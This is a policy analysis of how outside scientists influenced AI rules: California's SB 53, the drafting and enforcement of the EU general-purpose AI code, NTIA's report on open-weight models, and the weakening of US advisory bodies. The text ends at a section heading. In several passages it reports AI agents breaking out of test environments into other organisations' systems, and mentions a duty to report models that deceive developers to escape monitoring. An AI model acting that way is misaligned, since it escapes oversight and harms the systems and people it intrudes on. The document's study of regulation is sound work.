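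A company can quietly abandon a voluntary framework. Under SB 53, it must publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it breaks its own rules. Companies must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, even when nobody has been hurt. But a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company to which the main duties apply, so a large developer may fear the bad publicity more.

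### The letters and the report

In 2024, California politicians could cite eminent scientists on either side of the bill. The legislature passed it, as Hinton and Bengio had wanted, and the governor vetoed it with arguments like those of Li and Ng. Such a dispute probably favours doing nothing, because a governor can veto a controversial bill over doubts alone but needs confidence in it to sign.

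The letter from Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig had failed to stop Newsom's veto, but fifteen weeks after the working group reported, he signed a bill that quoted its report. The science was much the same, and a good deal of it came from Bengio's international report. The law's list of catastrophic dangers (AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control) appears almost word for word in the California report, in a passage summarising Bengio's. This is the clearest route by which the international report influenced a binding law. This time Newsom had commissioned the advice himself, so it would have been awkward for him to reject a bill based on it.

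However, the group succeeded with an easier request. SB 53 leaves out the parts of SB 1047 that Li and the developers disliked most: the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing dangerous models and liability for catastrophes. It keeps the parts that neither side had much reason to oppose. The scientists who supported SB 1047 can also claim some of the credit. Newsom convened the working group to soften his veto of that bill, and two of the bill's three sponsors went on to sponsor SB 53. Perhaps the report's main effect was to make a smaller version of SB 1047 acceptable to Newsom.

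### After California

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it. New York followed that December, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models that takes effect in 2027. She had negotiated changes that brought it much closer to SB 53, and her office presented it as building on California's framework. The California report influenced the RAISE Act only indirectly, if at all. New York's legislature had passed the original bill five days before the working group published its final report. The working group had cited the New York proposal as an example of what states were considering.

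## The EU code of practice written by independent chairs

Thirteen outside experts wrote the detailed rules in the European Union's code of practice under the AI Act. This was a more direct role than experts had in California, where legislators chose which of their sentences to keep. The thirteen worked from September 2024 to July 2025, while developers and the American government pressed for a weaker text.

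### What the code is for

The AI Act places its duties on "providers", the companies that put a model on the European market. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models, which count as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. Releasing a model with systemic risk under an open licence does not exempt its provider from these duties.

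A company can't tell from such a list how much testing is enough, or who should do it. European technical standards would normally answer those questions, but nobody had written them for these models. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the code covers the period until those standards exist. The code is voluntary. The AI Office (2024), the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, said in its call for participants that providers could show compliance by other adequate means.

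This gave the companies a good deal of leverage over the drafters, because a code that no large developer signed would have been nearly useless. The arrangement came out of the final negotiations on the Act in December 2023. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, says that negotiators weakened most of the binding duties on general-purpose models in a 36-hour session and left important safeguards to the code.

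### The thirteen drafters

The Commission chose the chairs and vice-chairs after an open call for applications, and divided the work among four groups.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| Identifying and assessing risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
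| Technical ways to reduce risks | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Risk management inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

None of the thirteen worked at a frontier developer. Most were academics or worked at research organisations, and Schaake had been a member of the European Parliament. Bengio was already leading the international safety report, with Privitera as one of its lead writers, and Bommasani later became a lead author of the California report. When these documents agree, it is partly because some of the same people worked on them.

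Almost 1,000 people took part in the discussions. Each group was due to meet three times to discuss drafts (European Commission, 2024). The chairs and vice-chairs prepared the first draft from a public consultation and other contributions, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, the second in December and the third in March 2025. The final version was due by 2 May 2025, but the Commission did not receive it until 10 July.

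The experts wrote the code, but the AI Office ran the process, and outside consultants helped to summarise the written comments. The Commission and a board of national governments also had to approve the result. The chairs finished the text in private after the last round of comments, so the last changes are the hardest to trace.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The list of systemic risks is the clearest example of what the companies could change. The first draft included large-scale discrimination alongside risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The second draft separated systemic risks, which providers had to assess and reduce, from additional risks that they could merely consider. It still listed large-scale, illegal discrimination as a systemic risk.

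Google and Microsoft then argued that discrimination belonged with the optional risks. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobbying papers that both companies had sent to member states and found that they made this request in identical words. In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to the optional list. Providers would need to look for it only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group that took part in the drafting, objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

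The sequence of events suggests that the companies influenced the text, and the campaigners concluded that the companies "got their way". But the two conditions in the third draft also resemble the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers risks specific to high-impact capabilities and refers to reasonably foreseeable effects. The chairs might have moved discrimination for that reason, even without the lobbying. When they presented the third draft, they explained their approach only in general terms, as a balance between clear commitments and the flexibility to adapt as technology changes, according to the European Commission.

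In the final code, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination can therefore still count as a systemic risk, but companies have more room to decide that it doesn't.

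Experts who feared catastrophe kept most of the risks they wanted on this list, while people more worried about existing harms kept fewer of theirs. Gebru had complained about the same division in 2023. Developers had less reason to resist the four remaining risks, since several companies already tested for biological and cyber risks under their own safety policies.

### How outside testing stayed in

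A nonprofit representative who followed the drafting told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had also objected to outside evaluation, though far less than to the copyright provisions. The copyright provisions were much weaker in the third draft. For example, a duty to check whether other people's datasets were lawful became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

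The final code kept the requirement for outside evaluation, with two large exceptions. Qualified independent evaluators must test a model with systemic risk, in addition to the company's own staff. A company can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed an assessment, or if the company looked for evaluators early enough and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception could become a loophole, because the field has few qualified evaluators. To define who is qualified, the AI Office held a workshop on evaluators' skills and independence and published the European Commission's report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

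Even with these exceptions, the code the experts wrote is stricter than the AI Act. The Act requires providers to evaluate their models and conduct adversarial testing, but its text can be read as letting them do this themselves. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports, in Portuguese, that by November 2026 the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, was telling reporters that using external experts to test a very capable model "is an obligation of the AI Act". If the Commission now reads the law this way, a voluntary code drafted by outsiders has probably helped turn a vague duty to test models into a duty to let external experts test them, though a court could still disagree with her.

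### Who met the chairs

Most of the argument about the process was about meetings. Providers attended the same large sessions as everyone else, but they also had separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. The European Commission had announced these workshops in advance and explained in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that the code was mainly addressed to providers.

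Corporate Europe Observatory published its complaint in April 2025. By its count, the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations, and about 350 of them had no access to the provider workshops. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up almost half of the reported invitation list. The other participants had to submit questions in advance and vote on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. These participants could not unmute themselves or type comments during a meeting, so they reacted to speakers with emojis.

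The campaigners also said that participants never received minutes of the provider workshops, although the European Commission had promised to make them available to everyone in the plenary. Civil-society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft. Van der Geest recalled officials telling them that only minor changes were still possible.

Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Both complaints can be true, since a company can be one of 400 organisations taking part and still spend more time with the people writing the text. Jimmy Farrell, of the think tank Pour Demain, called the arrangement a possible compromise. The Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society, but the Commission had done so while giving providers direct access.

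The campaigners asked the Commission and the AI Office for comment but had received no reply when they published. Two months later, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati renewed the accusation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), writing that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

A separate dispute concerned the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). Wavestone had won a partner award from Microsoft, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several American providers. CEPS counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Euronews (2025) reported in June that the two campaign groups were taking a complaint about these ties to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints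 against EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, although they might be a political problem. Insiders said that the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments. The consultants had no vote on the text, but their summaries could have made objections look weaker than they were.

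Through the workshops, the Commission gave developers more of its time than most outsiders got. It said it invited them because they would have to follow the code, so the workshops aren't evidence that it favored them for understanding AI better or caring more about safety. Companies in other industries would expect the same treatment in talks about rules that affect them. Anthropic got the same invitation as Meta, and the thirteen outsiders who wrote the drafts didn't need to train a model to take part.

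### Signatures and refusals

Unlike the professors, the developers could also threaten not to sign the code. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on its participation. Euronews reported that the US government's mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter pushing back against the code. One civil-society representative thought the aim had become to give the companies just enough to get them to sign.

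Most of the companies signed the code. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, and EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* adds Amazon. Meta refused in July 2025, saying the code went well beyond the AI Act. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which Bengio and his colleagues had written about catastrophic risks, and rejected the parts on transparency and copyright.

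The concessions may well have persuaded some companies to sign. Google signed after the chairs had softened several provisions it disliked, but it might have signed a stricter text too, because refusing would not have freed it from the Act. Meta, which did not sign, has the same legal duties but cannot use the code to help prove that it meets them.

### What enforcement has added

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, one year after the duties began. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The AI Office can now demand information and evaluate models, and the Commission can fine providers or have a model withdrawn.

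The AI Office began at the end of August by writing to more than 30 companies, including some in China. The ten or so companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered the use of outside evaluators, and the Commission enclosed guidance on how such evaluations should work.

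On 6 November, it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. During tests that summer, the two companies' AI agents had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. The companies had reported incidents, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

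It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on sale, and lawyers quoted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) argue that the incidents fall under this exemption. Virkkunen maintains that the rules apply throughout a model's life cycle. If the lawyers are right, the code's requirements on loss of control could be weakest during the tests in which companies first lose control of a model.

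Outside experts have also criticised how the Commission uses its new powers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that Stuart Russell and several nonprofits asked EU leaders to follow up the questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Uuk is not neutral on enforcement, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but he is summarising a public letter.

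### The scientific panel

The AI Act also gives outside experts a continuing role in enforcement through a scientific panel of up to 60 people. Its members serve renewable two-year terms and advise the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models. The Commission called for candidates in June 2025 and appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began.

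National governments limited the choice of panel members. Each EU country must have at least one member and no country can have more than three, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. At least 80% must come from the EU or a few associated European countries. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that every small country had a specialist in frontier models. He preferred people who had tested such models from outside the companies, and thought earlier European expert groups had contained too many generalists.

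He got part of what he wanted. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists among the members Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the evaluator Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked at METR. Bengio, Samwald, Anderljung and Castets-Renard, four of the code's thirteen drafters, are also members. They know as well as anyone what the code was supposed to mean, but they are also advising on the enforcement of rules they helped to write.

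The panel's conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than any the UN's AI panel has published. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, members may not be employed by a provider or have a contract with one during their term, and their declarations of interest must be public. That wording bars members, but not their employers, from having contracts with providers, so the declarations matter most for members who work for independent evaluators.

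If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that can lead the Commission to use its powers but doesn't bind it to act. Neither Bengio's report nor the UN panel has an equivalent mechanism. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which describes the panel's work up to late November 2026, mentions no alert. An alert after the summer's incidents would have added little, since the AI Office already knew about them, though not always from the companies.

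The panel's members instead contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their safety practices. Officials would probably have asked something similar without the panel. But a provider can be fined for giving incorrect or misleading answers to such a request, whereas no company risked a fine by ignoring the pause letter.

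## Experts who doubt catastrophic risk, and the US decision on open models

Companies that sign the EU code must always assess the risk of losing control of their models. Some outside experts think fears like this distract governments or lead them to write bad rules. These experts ask governments for different things, though people often treat them as one camp, and some want heavier duties on AI companies.

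### Three different doubts

Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender put existing harms first, and they wanted substantial regulation. In reply to the pause letter, which had cited their work, they and two co-authors demanded laws requiring companies to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and to disclose their training data and the design of their models.

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as earlier technologies did, which would leave time to adapt. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, as quoted by Casper and colleagues, they call estimates of the risk from human-level AI "not meaningful" because there is no past data to calibrate them against. They want governments to find out what a restriction would prevent before imposing it, and to strengthen defences that work whatever tool an attacker uses.

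Ng and LeCun, who both opposed SB 1047, worry most about rules that would apply to research. Ng wanted to regulate uses of AI, and LeCun wants to regulate products but not research or the open release of models. LeCun was still at Meta, which gave its models away, so his argument matched his employer's interests.

A government could do everything Ng asked for without doing anything Gebru asked for. A demand for more evidence can also be an argument against acting on existing harms. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics, who saw no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI and called action against it a solution in search of a problem.

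Scientists don't always fit into one group. Dawn Song of Berkeley co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks with Bengio and Hinton. She also co-wrote the paper that gave doubters their most useful argument in Washington, during a government inquiry into open-weight models.

### The test of marginal risk

In October 2023, Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on powerful models with widely available weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately, which suits hospitals and banks with confidential data. People with the weights can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. That July, Bengio had told the Senate that governments should stop developers from releasing the weights of more large models.

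In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed first asking how much risk an open model adds beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They called this the marginal risk, turned the idea into six steps, and tried them on two threats. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces the idea to an earlier Stanford policy brief, which Bommasani and Kapoor also co-wrote.

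| Step | Finding flaws in software to attack | Making sexual images of people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search | Individuals or online groups target people they know, or public figures |
| 2. Risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
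| 3. Existing defences | Defenders can run the same tools first, and some firms pay for reports of flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious success with an open model | Amateurs can use models tuned to depict a particular person, and have harmed real victims |
| 5. Ease of new defences | AI also helps defenders | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
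| 6. Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |
| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

The example shows why the test appealed to people who disagreed about AI in general. The test doesn't always favour openness, and applying it here showed that the greater danger was the kind of harm Gebru wanted governments to take seriously. It also led to the specific suggestion that governments and platforms can act against versions of the image models built to depict particular people, even though nobody can withdraw the models themselves.

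The result for software depended on the models available in early 2024. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that escaped in 2026 did not run on open-weight models, but their escapes are a reason to repeat the analysis before applying the word "low" to newer models.

The paper also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found only one complete analysis, on child sexual abuse material. One of the incomplete studies, on biological weapons, showed that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic. But that information was already on the internet, and two other studies found that language models did not significantly improve on internet access. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong.

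The test has limits, most of which its inventors acknowledged. It doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. In a footnote, its inventors also set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios", so the test leaves out the main risk for anyone who, like Bengio, most fears losing control of AI.

### What the academics and the companies asked for

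The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that ran the inquiry, asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332. Twenty-one people signed the academics' comment, Stanford HAI's *Response NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), which they sent on 27 March. They included Narayanan, Kapoor, Bommasani, Raji, Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake, who later chaired a group drafting the EU code. Employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face were among the 25 people who wrote the earlier paper, but none of them signed the comment. Some signatories still had a stake in the outcome, since one worked for Mozilla AI and another for the Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software.

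The academics wanted NTIA to compare open models with closed ones and with existing technology, and wanted the government to fund more of this research. They suggested that policymakers consider requiring companies to disclose more. They thought there was too little evidence for a "decisive recommendation" on the risks, but wrote that regulation should broaden access to safe models. They also warned that holding open developers liable for what others did with their models could discourage openness.

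Companies also used the term "marginal risk". In a footnote, NTIA quotes seventeen commenters in support of looking at marginal risk, including Meta, Microsoft, GitHub, Databricks and the US Chamber of Commerce. The trade association SIIA (2024) cited Bommasani and Kapoor directly. The academics had asked the government to assess marginal risk, but some companies had already reached a conclusion. Databricks wrote that the benefits of open models "substantially outweigh the marginal risks", even for the most advanced models. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, said that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions.

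Unlike professors, Meta could also point to government use of its own product. Meta (2024) told NTIA that departments across the US government were already building tools on Llama 2, its open-weight model, so restricting future versions might have inconvenienced the government itself. According to Bastian, in *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI*, Meta also argued that closed models often look secure only because their flaws can go unnoticed for a long time.

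Developers that kept their best models closed did not ask for restrictions either, although some people had suspected them of wanting regulation that would shut out competitors. Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledged the value of open source in their comments. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for American Progress, which are usually to the left of the Chamber of Commerce, also supported open models.

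### The July 2024 report

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time". It recommended that officials gather and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act, including by limiting access to some future models. NTIA thought that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear.

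The academics influenced the text directly. NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk, cited the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, and copied two passages from it with the words "as some academics note". The first quotation in NTIA's footnote on marginal risk also matches a paragraph in the academics' comment word for word, though NTIA credits it to the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, a network of scholars to which Nelson also belonged. That group's own comment, AIPGWG (2024), took its definition of marginal risk from Kapoor's paper, so NTIA received the idea from several sources that shared an origin.

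NTIA made the test harder to meet, however. Kapoor and colleagues had compared open models with closed models or older technology. For NTIA, a risk counted as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. Open models pose more of it than closed models do.
2. Large, general-purpose models pose more of it than other technology does.
3. Future open models would add to what existing open models already allow.

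The third condition makes sense for a government that can't recall what people have downloaded. It also means each release raises the baseline for the next. If every new model helps a would-be poisoner slightly more than the previous one, each increase may look too small to justify stopping a release, even though the total is large. NTIA saw part of this problem and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

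NTIA's inquiry also probably left out models that caused some of the best-documented harm. The executive order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, but many of the image models that worried Kapoor and colleagues were small enough to run on a phone. NTIA acknowledged that many capable open models were smaller than the order's threshold, and that size was a poor guide to what image generators could do.

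NTIA's press release was bolder than its report. The report said that current evidence could not settle whether restrictions were warranted or ever would be, but the press release, NTIA (2024), was headlined "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation". By the following spring, Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) described the report as advising developers to publish the weights of general-purpose models, although NTIA had left that choice to them.

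### How much evidence a rule needs

In the 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Li and sixteen co-authors, including Bommasani, Narayanan, Nelson and Song, asked for a high standard of evidence for any "highly committal policy". They set four milestones: a classification of risks, research on the marginal risk of AI for each one, a classification of possible policies, and a plan for which policies would suit which conditions. Several of them had company ties that the article did not list.

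Casper and colleagues replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that these milestones were easy to agree with but "unworkably vague". Their main objection was that the available evidence is a biased sample:

- Companies choose what to reveal. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report explaining why.
- Researchers study what they can measure. They can easily spot a model that insults an ethnic group, but subtler prejudice takes more work to find.
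- Disasters may give little warning. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch.

They also compared calls for more evidence about AI with a doctor's 1965 statements to Congress about tobacco and a climate policy critic's 1990 statements. The resemblance is striking, but it proves less than they suggest. People who demand more evidence are sometimes right, and the fact that tobacco companies used an argument doesn't show whether it is sound when applied to AI.

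Their distinction between substantive and process regulation is more useful. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how a developer works and what it must document, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require a label, which provides the missing information. Casper and colleagues listed fifteen process measures, such as registering models, commissioning outside risk assessments and reporting incidents. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

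NTIA had already conceded much of this argument. It warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model's weights might appear only after somebody had released a model with the dangerous abilities, when it would be too late to restrict that model.

The two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors asked for a high standard only for highly committal policies. They supported incident reporting and a registry, but didn't say what regulators should do about either. In his later paper on NeurIPS, Bommasani admits that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly. He also complains that there is very little evidence about what people use AI models for, even though researchers submitted more than 25,000 papers to the conference that year. Professors can't fill that gap just by writing more papers, because companies hold the records. This supports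 Casper and colleagues' central point.

California later adopted SB 53, which both sides could accept because it consists mostly of process rules. They still disagree about substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing the weights of a dangerous model. If lawmakers wait for proof of danger, a developer could make a release that nobody can reverse. But a ban without that proof could deprive researchers and small companies of a harmless model.

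Kapoor and colleagues developed the marginal risk test to assess the misuse of open models, but others have used it for other purposes. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in December 2024 that governments should not depart from existing regulation at all until they understood the marginal risks of AI. That approach might delay even a requirement to collect evidence about those risks.

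### *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their general view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity, which took decades to transform industry, partly because owners had to redesign their factories around electric motors. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and widespread adoption, which they expect to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also think people can limit how much power they give to a capable system, so greater ability need not mean loss of control.

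They therefore advise governments to make society more resilient, for instance by improving ordinary cyber defences, and to collect better evidence about how people use AI and what goes wrong. They advise against restricting powerful models to a few organisations, because such controls are hard to enforce and concentrate power in the companies that keep access.

The main reply came from the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Their scenario, published the same month, describes AI speeding up AI research itself. If they are right, slow adoption in hospitals and factories is little reassurance, since the decisive changes could happen inside a few AI companies first. Several people from both sides later wrote a joint article agreeing that AI matching people at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they still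 disagreed about whether it would.

The escapes of 2026 are stronger evidence against the essay's confident claims about control than against its forecast of slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that engineers in every industry learn from failures and improve their safeguards. But that requires companies to notice their failures, and Virkkunen doubted that they always did.

### Persuaded, or already willing?

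The essay can't explain NTIA's decision, which came nine months earlier. The paper on marginal risk could, but NTIA would probably have reached much the same conclusion without it. NTIA said that its approach followed "longstanding U.S. government policies" supporting wide access to digital technology. None of the three leading closed developers asked for restrictions. And since NTIA found the evidence inconclusive, its existing support for wide access determined the outcome. A more cautious government could have responded to the same evidence by pausing the release of the largest models until it knew more.

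The academics' clearest influence was therefore on NTIA's reasoning. Officials used the definition, the method and the respectable reason to wait that the academics had given them. A future government that wants to restrict open models will have to explain why they fail a test that its own Commerce Department adopted. Bengio, another outside expert, had unsuccessfully asked for the opposite result, so the case is weak evidence of how outsiders fare against companies.

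Later events also suggest that the argument for openness depended little on the academics. Both the academics and NTIA had wanted the government to gather more evidence. After President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, Casper and colleagues warned that this might permanently stall a Commerce Department proposal to make companies report on their models and computing power. Support for open models continued, but with a different justification. That spring, OpenAI told the White House that offering both open and closed models would encourage "the building of AI on American rails".

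## Washington after January 2025: fewer places for outside scientists

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required developers to report on their largest models and directed agencies to gather evidence. NTIA, for example, had asked the public for comments on open-weight models, and a professor could respond without having contacts in Washington. Outside scientists could also advise the federal government through three standing bodies, but by the end of 2026 none of them worked as it had before.

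| Channel | End of 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 executive order | Agencies gathered evidence under it | Revoked |
| President's science council | 19 academics among 28 members | One academic among the first 13 members |
| National AI Advisory Committee | Academics, executives and nonprofit leaders met and issued advice | Still required by law, but with no meetings scheduled as of July 2025 |
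| AI Safety Institute | Government scientists tested frontier models | Renamed twice; no permanent director |

### The president's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) covers all of science. Trump ordered a new council in January 2025 but named its first members only on 25 March 2026, according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists thirteen people:

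- seven from large technology companies: Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sergey Brin (Google), Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (Oracle), Michael Dell (Dell), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) and Lisa Su (AMD);
- three investors and entrepreneurs: Marc Andreessen, Fred Ehrsam and David Friedberg;
- two heads of nuclear-energy start-ups: Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard;
- one academic: John Martinis, a quantum physicist who won a Nobel Prize in 2025.

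Kratsios and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, became the council's co-chairs. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*, reprinted from *Nature*, gives the numbers for earlier councils.

| Council | Members, excluding chairs | Academic researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, first term | 13 | 7 | 54% |
| Biden | 28 | 19 | 68% |
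| Trump, March 2026 | 13 | 1 | 8% |

Trump gave academics just over half of the council's seats in his first term, so having a Republican president doesn't alone explain the change. Kenny Evans, a science-policy specialist at Rice University, told Nature that the council's membership has always reflected a president's priorities, which for Trump were AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion. Trump can still add up to eleven members.

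The loss of expertise on AI is probably smaller than the numbers suggest. Most of Biden's nineteen academics presumably studied something else, and some of the executives are distinguished engineers. Brin, Huang and Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering, according to the National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). The council's independence is a bigger problem, because Zuckerberg and Brin have large stakes in companies that train frontier models, and Huang sells those companies their chips.

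That problem became more serious in October 2026, when the new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risk from PCAST at its first official meeting, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Trump had just created the force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its name uses the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", so a council that includes the head of Meta will advise on whether companies like Meta can control their models.

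Zuckerberg could stay out of that part of the work. Staff at a federally funded research centre also prepare most PCAST reports, so people with no stake in the companies may write much of the text. The task force plans to consult developers, consumer groups, civil-liberties advocates and law enforcement, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The White House did not mention universities.

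### The committee that Congress requires

Congress created the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee through a statute that requires the commerce secretary to appoint members from universities, companies, nonprofits and federal laboratories, according to PolicyRisk's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first members in 2022. They included at least five academics, such as the Cornell computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, and at least six people from companies, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Google's James Manyika was vice-chair. Companies therefore had substantial influence on federal advice about AI before Trump returned.

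Eight days after Trump's inauguration, the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) voted for a draft report to his administration. The draft put American competitiveness and innovation first among its priorities, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). This order suggests that the members wanted the new president to read it. The draft (NAIAC, 2025) also credited Trump with signing the law that created the committee. But he had vetoed the defence bill that contained that law, and Congress had overridden him.

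The memberships of the committee's chair and vice-chair ran until April 2025. By July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which staffs the committee, had no meetings scheduled, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*. The committee appears to have lapsed without announcement, although its statute remained in force in 2026. It had given academics a regular place to put their views to the president, though its advice was never binding.

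### The testing centre

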